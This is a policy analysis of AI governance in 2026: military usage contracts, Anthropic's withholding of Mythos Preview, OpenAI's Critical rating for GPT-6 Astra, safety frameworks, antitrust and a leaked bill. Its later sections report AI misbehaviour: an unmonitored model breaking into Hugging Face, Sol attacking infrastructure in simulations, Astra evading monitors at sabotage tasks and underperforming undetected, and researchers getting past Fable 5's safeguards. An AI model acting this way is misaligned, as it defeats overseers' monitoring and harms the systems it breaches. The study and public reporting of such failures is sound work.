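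The case was still open in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. Unless the court changes the result, the department can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 law, despite Anthropic's victory in California.

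### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the ban on Anthropic. The extracts it published allow the department to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. A few days later, the parties added a ban on deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans.

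Google's classified agreement, described earlier, contains similar limits but no right of veto. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard in February.

| Supplier | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans | What the supplier can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the dispute | Prohibited lethal autonomous warfare | Prohibited mass surveillance | Nothing directly |
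| OpenAI, in published extracts | No independent direction where existing rules require human control | No deliberate domestic surveillance | Some use, through its own safety software and security-cleared staff |
| Google, as reported | Should not be used without appropriate human supervision | Should not be used for domestic mass surveillance | No means of checking reported |

OpenAI's limit on weapons depends heavily on the department's own rules. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve every attack, so a weapon could attack without approval and still comply. OpenAI says its agreement refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed, which would at least stop the department from loosening the limit by rewriting the directive.

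OpenAI has a better chance of detecting a violation than Anthropic had, because it keeps its models in the cloud and runs its own safety software there. But this software can check only what passes through the model. If a model returns a list of 50 targets, the software cannot detect whether an officer then studies each one or sends the whole list to a weapon. The software may detect surveillance more easily, since a request to trace thousands of named Americans would appear in the prompt.

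In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the reported safety layer as "safety theater". His judgement is not independent, because OpenAI had just won the business his company lost. To judge the safety layer, an outsider would need to know how often it blocks a request and whether the department can override it. If the department can, the software provides visibility but little control; otherwise, OpenAI has some of the power over lawful operations that Hegseth refused to give Anthropic.

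Google's reported wording is weaker. "Should not" may express an expectation rather than a duty, and Google could not stop a lawful use that went against the wording. Google might still protest, but Anthropic's experience gives it a reason to do so quietly.

### Contracts or legislation

A contract can take effect quickly and can reflect a particular model's weaknesses. If a supplier learns in testing that its model confuses ambulances with army lorries, it can forbid customers from using it to identify vehicles that same week. Congress might need years to legislate, by which time the model would be obsolete. Manufacturers in other trades commonly set such limits, for example by stating that a crane must not lift more than five tonnes.

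But a crane's buyer can usually test the limit and may choose to accept the risk. The department could argue that it should have the same freedom with Claude, provided that it takes responsibility for failures. Taking responsibility would address Anthropic's concern about its own liability, but it would not help a civilian killed by mistake, who had no part in the contract.

Contractual limits also apply only to the companies that insist on them. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. If four companies refuse to support a form of surveillance and a fifth agrees, the government can buy from the fifth, and the people under surveillance are no better off. The terms may be secret too, and a company can drop them under commercial pressure, as Google did with its pledge.

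Legislation would apply to every supplier and to models the government built itself. Elected representatives would set the limits, which answers the department's objection to a private veto, and committees with security clearance could inspect the records. The main drawback is that Congress may not act, or may leave human judgment undefined, as the June draft on autonomous weapons does.

The limit on surveillance belongs in legislation because it concerns the rights of people who never agreed to the contract, and the case for it does not depend on how accurate Claude is. If Anthropic is right that existing law was not written for AI, a term in one company's contract can only temporarily substitute for a new law.

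Autonomous weapons probably need both statutory and contractual limits. A statute could require realistic tests, a maximum error rate for each use and reports of failures, while contracts could list the conditions in which a particular model had not been tested. The department would then refuse a use because the model had failed a public standard, and the supplier's approval would matter less. For either limit, Congress would need someone outside the chain of command to read the logs, because a statute that nobody can check would have the same main weakness as Anthropic's contract.

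## AI companies that hold back their own models

A company can also refuse to sell a model that it does not trust customers with. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at hacking. Nine weeks later, the company released a model of the same class to the public with new safeguards.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced on 7 April that Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times.

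An attacker could use the same skill to break in. Anthropic expected other developers to have equally capable models soon, and wanted defenders to start fixing flaws before then. It therefore gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Access later widened to several hundred organisations, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*.

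The software developer Simon Willison thought the restriction sounded necessary. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who complained that Anthropic was advertising a powerful model that nobody else could evaluate. Most researchers had no access, but the British government's AI Security Institute did, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as "a step up" over earlier ones.

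### What Epoch AI concluded

In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review separates finding a flaw from writing an exploit (the code that takes advantage of it), two skills that Anthropic had mentioned together.

Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, most of them on writing exploits, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

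The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also funded much extra searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited piece of software whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners.

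Epoch AI's conclusion supports the decision to withhold the model better than it supports some of the publicity. The model had clearly improved at developing exploits, which attackers need but defenders can often fix a flaw without. Defenders also benefited, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and saves them from checking false alarms.

### The public release in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. They are the same model, but Fable 5 has extra classifiers that look for dangerous requests. When a request concerns hacking, or most kinds of biology and chemistry, an older model answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic reported that this happened in less than 5 per cent of sessions.

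Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour, and did not find one. The UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic also began storing business customers' traffic with these models for 30 days to investigate attacks. This took some privacy from customers but gave Anthropic the visibility it lacked when the military used Claude.

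The delay gave defenders nine weeks to fix flaws before the public had a model of this class, and gave Anthropic time to build the classifiers. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the classifiers in the month before the launch. It gave up wider sales during those nine weeks, and security researchers outside the programme had to work with weaker tools. Nobody has measured how many attacks the delay prevented. If Epoch AI's central estimate is right, a model on the earlier trend would have matched Mythos Preview around November, so the delay used up a little under a third of Anthropic's lead.

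A second interruption came three days after the launch, when the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers could get Fable 5 to identify some software flaws despite its safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, could find the same flaws. Access resumed on 1 July with a classifier that blocked the researchers' technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked a larger number of harmless coding requests.

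Anthropic is an interested party, but its comparison with other models is the right kind of evidence, because a jailbreak matters much less if it unlocks only what a cheaper model already does. The company has started drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would rate jailbreaks by the capability they add, the number of tasks they work for, the effort an attack takes and how easily others could discover the technique.

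### How a safety framework should trigger restraint

Anthropic decided what to do about Mythos Preview after it saw the model's results. A safety framework is meant to settle such decisions before a model is ready for release. It names a dangerous capability, a test for that capability and the safeguards a company must have if the test shows that a model has it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for hacking:

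| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| Before release | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | The same duty, at the higher level of risk |
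| During development | Security controls, plus safeguards against the model's own misconduct in large-scale internal use | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security standards |

OpenAI starts with automated tests. If the results are unclear, its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, can ask for deeper studies, such as attacks on the model by human experts. The group recommends what to do, senior management decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

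OpenAI's framework lets the company run the tests, set the standard and decide whether a model meets it. The company may also lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI announces the change, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra

The Critical level had its first trial in August 2026. Shortly before, during a hacking test, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That model "was never being monitored", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

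The decisions on Astra then came quickly:

- On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It paused internal work on the model that did not meet new security controls.
- On 18 August, it disclosed a two-week pause in some training of its latest models. Its largest planned training run was still on hold.
- On 28 August, it restarted that run.
- On 1 September, it rated Astra Critical and declared the safeguards sufficient for release.
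- On 3 September, it released the model.

Whether OpenAI kept to its framework depends on when the duty to halt began. If it began on 7 August, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra until it had specified adequate standards. It stopped only part of the work, although it could argue that the controls it listed that day were the start of those standards. If the duty began with the formal rating, no halt was necessary, because OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the rating and the sufficient safeguards together. A company can avoid a halt this way whenever it finishes the safeguards before the assessment. That may be a sensible order of work, but it makes the duty to halt much weaker than it looks.

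OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. By 18 August 2026 it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's September announcement still linked to the 2025 version.

In tests with prompts designed to trick it, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would have more than an 80 per cent chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI therefore also added classifiers, treated suspicious accounts more strictly and limited access to the most advanced hacking functions.

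It also tested whether the model would misbehave without a malicious user. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none. A monitor now reads Astra's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools, and can stop the work. Yet OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded at sabotage tasks, and it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected.

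Outsiders have checked Astra's Critical rating better than its safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular found Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, up from 34 for Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts did see Astra break into a hardened browser. In December, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that the model had taken over the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, which supports the Critical rating. The decision that the safeguards were good enough rested on an internal report, and only a summary of it is public.

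### Anthropic's weaker promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* originally committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. The third version, from February 2026, no longer commits Anthropic to pause unilaterally. It separates the company's own plans from measures Anthropic thinks the whole industry should adopt, and relies more on published risk reports.

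Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development. Epoch AI estimated that if Anthropic had never released a model like Mythos Preview, the rest of the industry would probably have caught up within about seven months. That is a short delay for a company to risk its business over, but it would give people considerable time to repair software.

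Six weeks after the revision dropped the promise, Anthropic still held back Mythos Preview. But without the promise, outsiders have less to hold the company to when it next decides whether to release a model.

### Models that never leave the company

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies reportedly have models far more powerful than their public ones and found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Employees are also debating whether future models should stay internal permanently.

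OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

Anthropic's reply is correct but incomplete. An internal model still writes code, runs experiments and helps to train its successors, often with access to the company's own systems. The model that broke into Hugging Face had no public users. Anthropic's models also took unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. Keeping a model internal protects the public from malicious customers, which was the main worry with Mythos Preview, but it does little about a model that misbehaves on its own.

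Holding back a model removes most of the ways outsiders learn about it. A public release normally brings a safety report, independent tests and millions of users who notice faults. In its framework, OpenAI promises to publish results for major deployments, but these need not include a model that only its staff can use.

Internal monitoring can fill part of the gap. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. If the monitor reports a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

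Somebody outside the company still has to check that this happens. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company brought in assessors from the research organisations Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in November 2026. They work on site, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The arrangement could give outsiders their first regular view of unreleased models. Its value will depend on whether the assessors can publish findings OpenAI dislikes and whether they can see the strongest models as well as those close to release.

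### Revenue and spending commitments

Holding back a model gets more expensive as a company grows. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter and had committed to spending about $895 billion in future, mostly on computing. At that rate, it would take about 13 years to bring in $895 billion in revenue. The company therefore needs to keep growing fast, and it needs new models to do so.

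If a withheld model would have raised revenue by 10%, a hypothetical figure, a three-month delay would cost $1.7 billion. That is far more than the $100 million of free use in Project Glasswing. The delay could also reduce later revenue, because customers who switch to rivals in the meantime may not come back.

### Antitrust law and agreements to slow down

A joint pause would remove much of this pressure, since no company would lose customers to another, but it might be illegal. US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that reduce what they sell, and an agreement to delay new models could be treated as one.

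On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, from the Associated Press, reports that the plaintiffs allege the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development. Public statements alone are a weak basis for that claim, because the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that plaintiffs must plead facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just similar behavior. Even a weak lawsuit, however, can make lawyers wary of further meetings between rival companies.

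Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce asked about the question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The disagreement is partly about what the companies want to discuss. Anthropic is already working with competitors on the scale for rating jailbreaks, and it seems companies can share that kind of technical information without an antitrust waiver. An agreement not to release any model before March could prevent serious harm, but it would also protect each company from competition, and a broad exemption could let companies use safety as an excuse to keep prices high. Guidance could quickly allow companies to share technical information. A government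 could make private agreements to delay releases unnecessary by ordering every company to meet the same standard before release.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has tried to use its ownership structure to protect its restraint from investors. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and the trustees may not directly hold company stock. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) explains that the seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost all other matters. Public shareholders, who have been able to buy stock since November, therefore cannot force the company to release a model.

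The trust chooses directors but does not approve each release, so its influence is slow and indirect. Its power has no end date but can be amended. The founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in their holding company for 90 days. The structure lets Anthropic's leaders resist pressure to release a model but does not require them to. If the founders and the trust's directors agree to take a risk, outside shareholders have almost no power to stop them.

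The trust cannot restrain OpenAI or Google either, which is the problem that led Anthropic to weaken its promise to pause.

### The bill leaked in October

Legislation could bind every company, and Anthropic has called for strong rules that apply equally to all developers of the most advanced models. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and it would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

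The June export controls show why a company would want a court involved. The government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 based on one report, which led Anthropic to suspend it for everyone. If Anthropic's tests were right, the danger was slight. A judge who heard that weaker models could do the same might have refused the order.

The "imminent" test is much harder to justify. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, it feared what attackers might do over the following months but could not have named an attack that was about to happen. Under the leaked wording, a less careful company might have released the same model without safeguards while government lawyers were still looking for proof. A better rule would let officials delay a release for a few weeks on reasonable evidence and require a court's approval for anything longer.

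A company that can hire any evaluator has an incentive to choose a lenient one. Licensing evaluators would give them a reason to be strict, because a regulator could withdraw their licences.

Overriding state AI laws could matter most for models that companies keep internal. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. If Congress overrode this requirement without replacing it, officials would know less about the models that most worry the companies' own employees.
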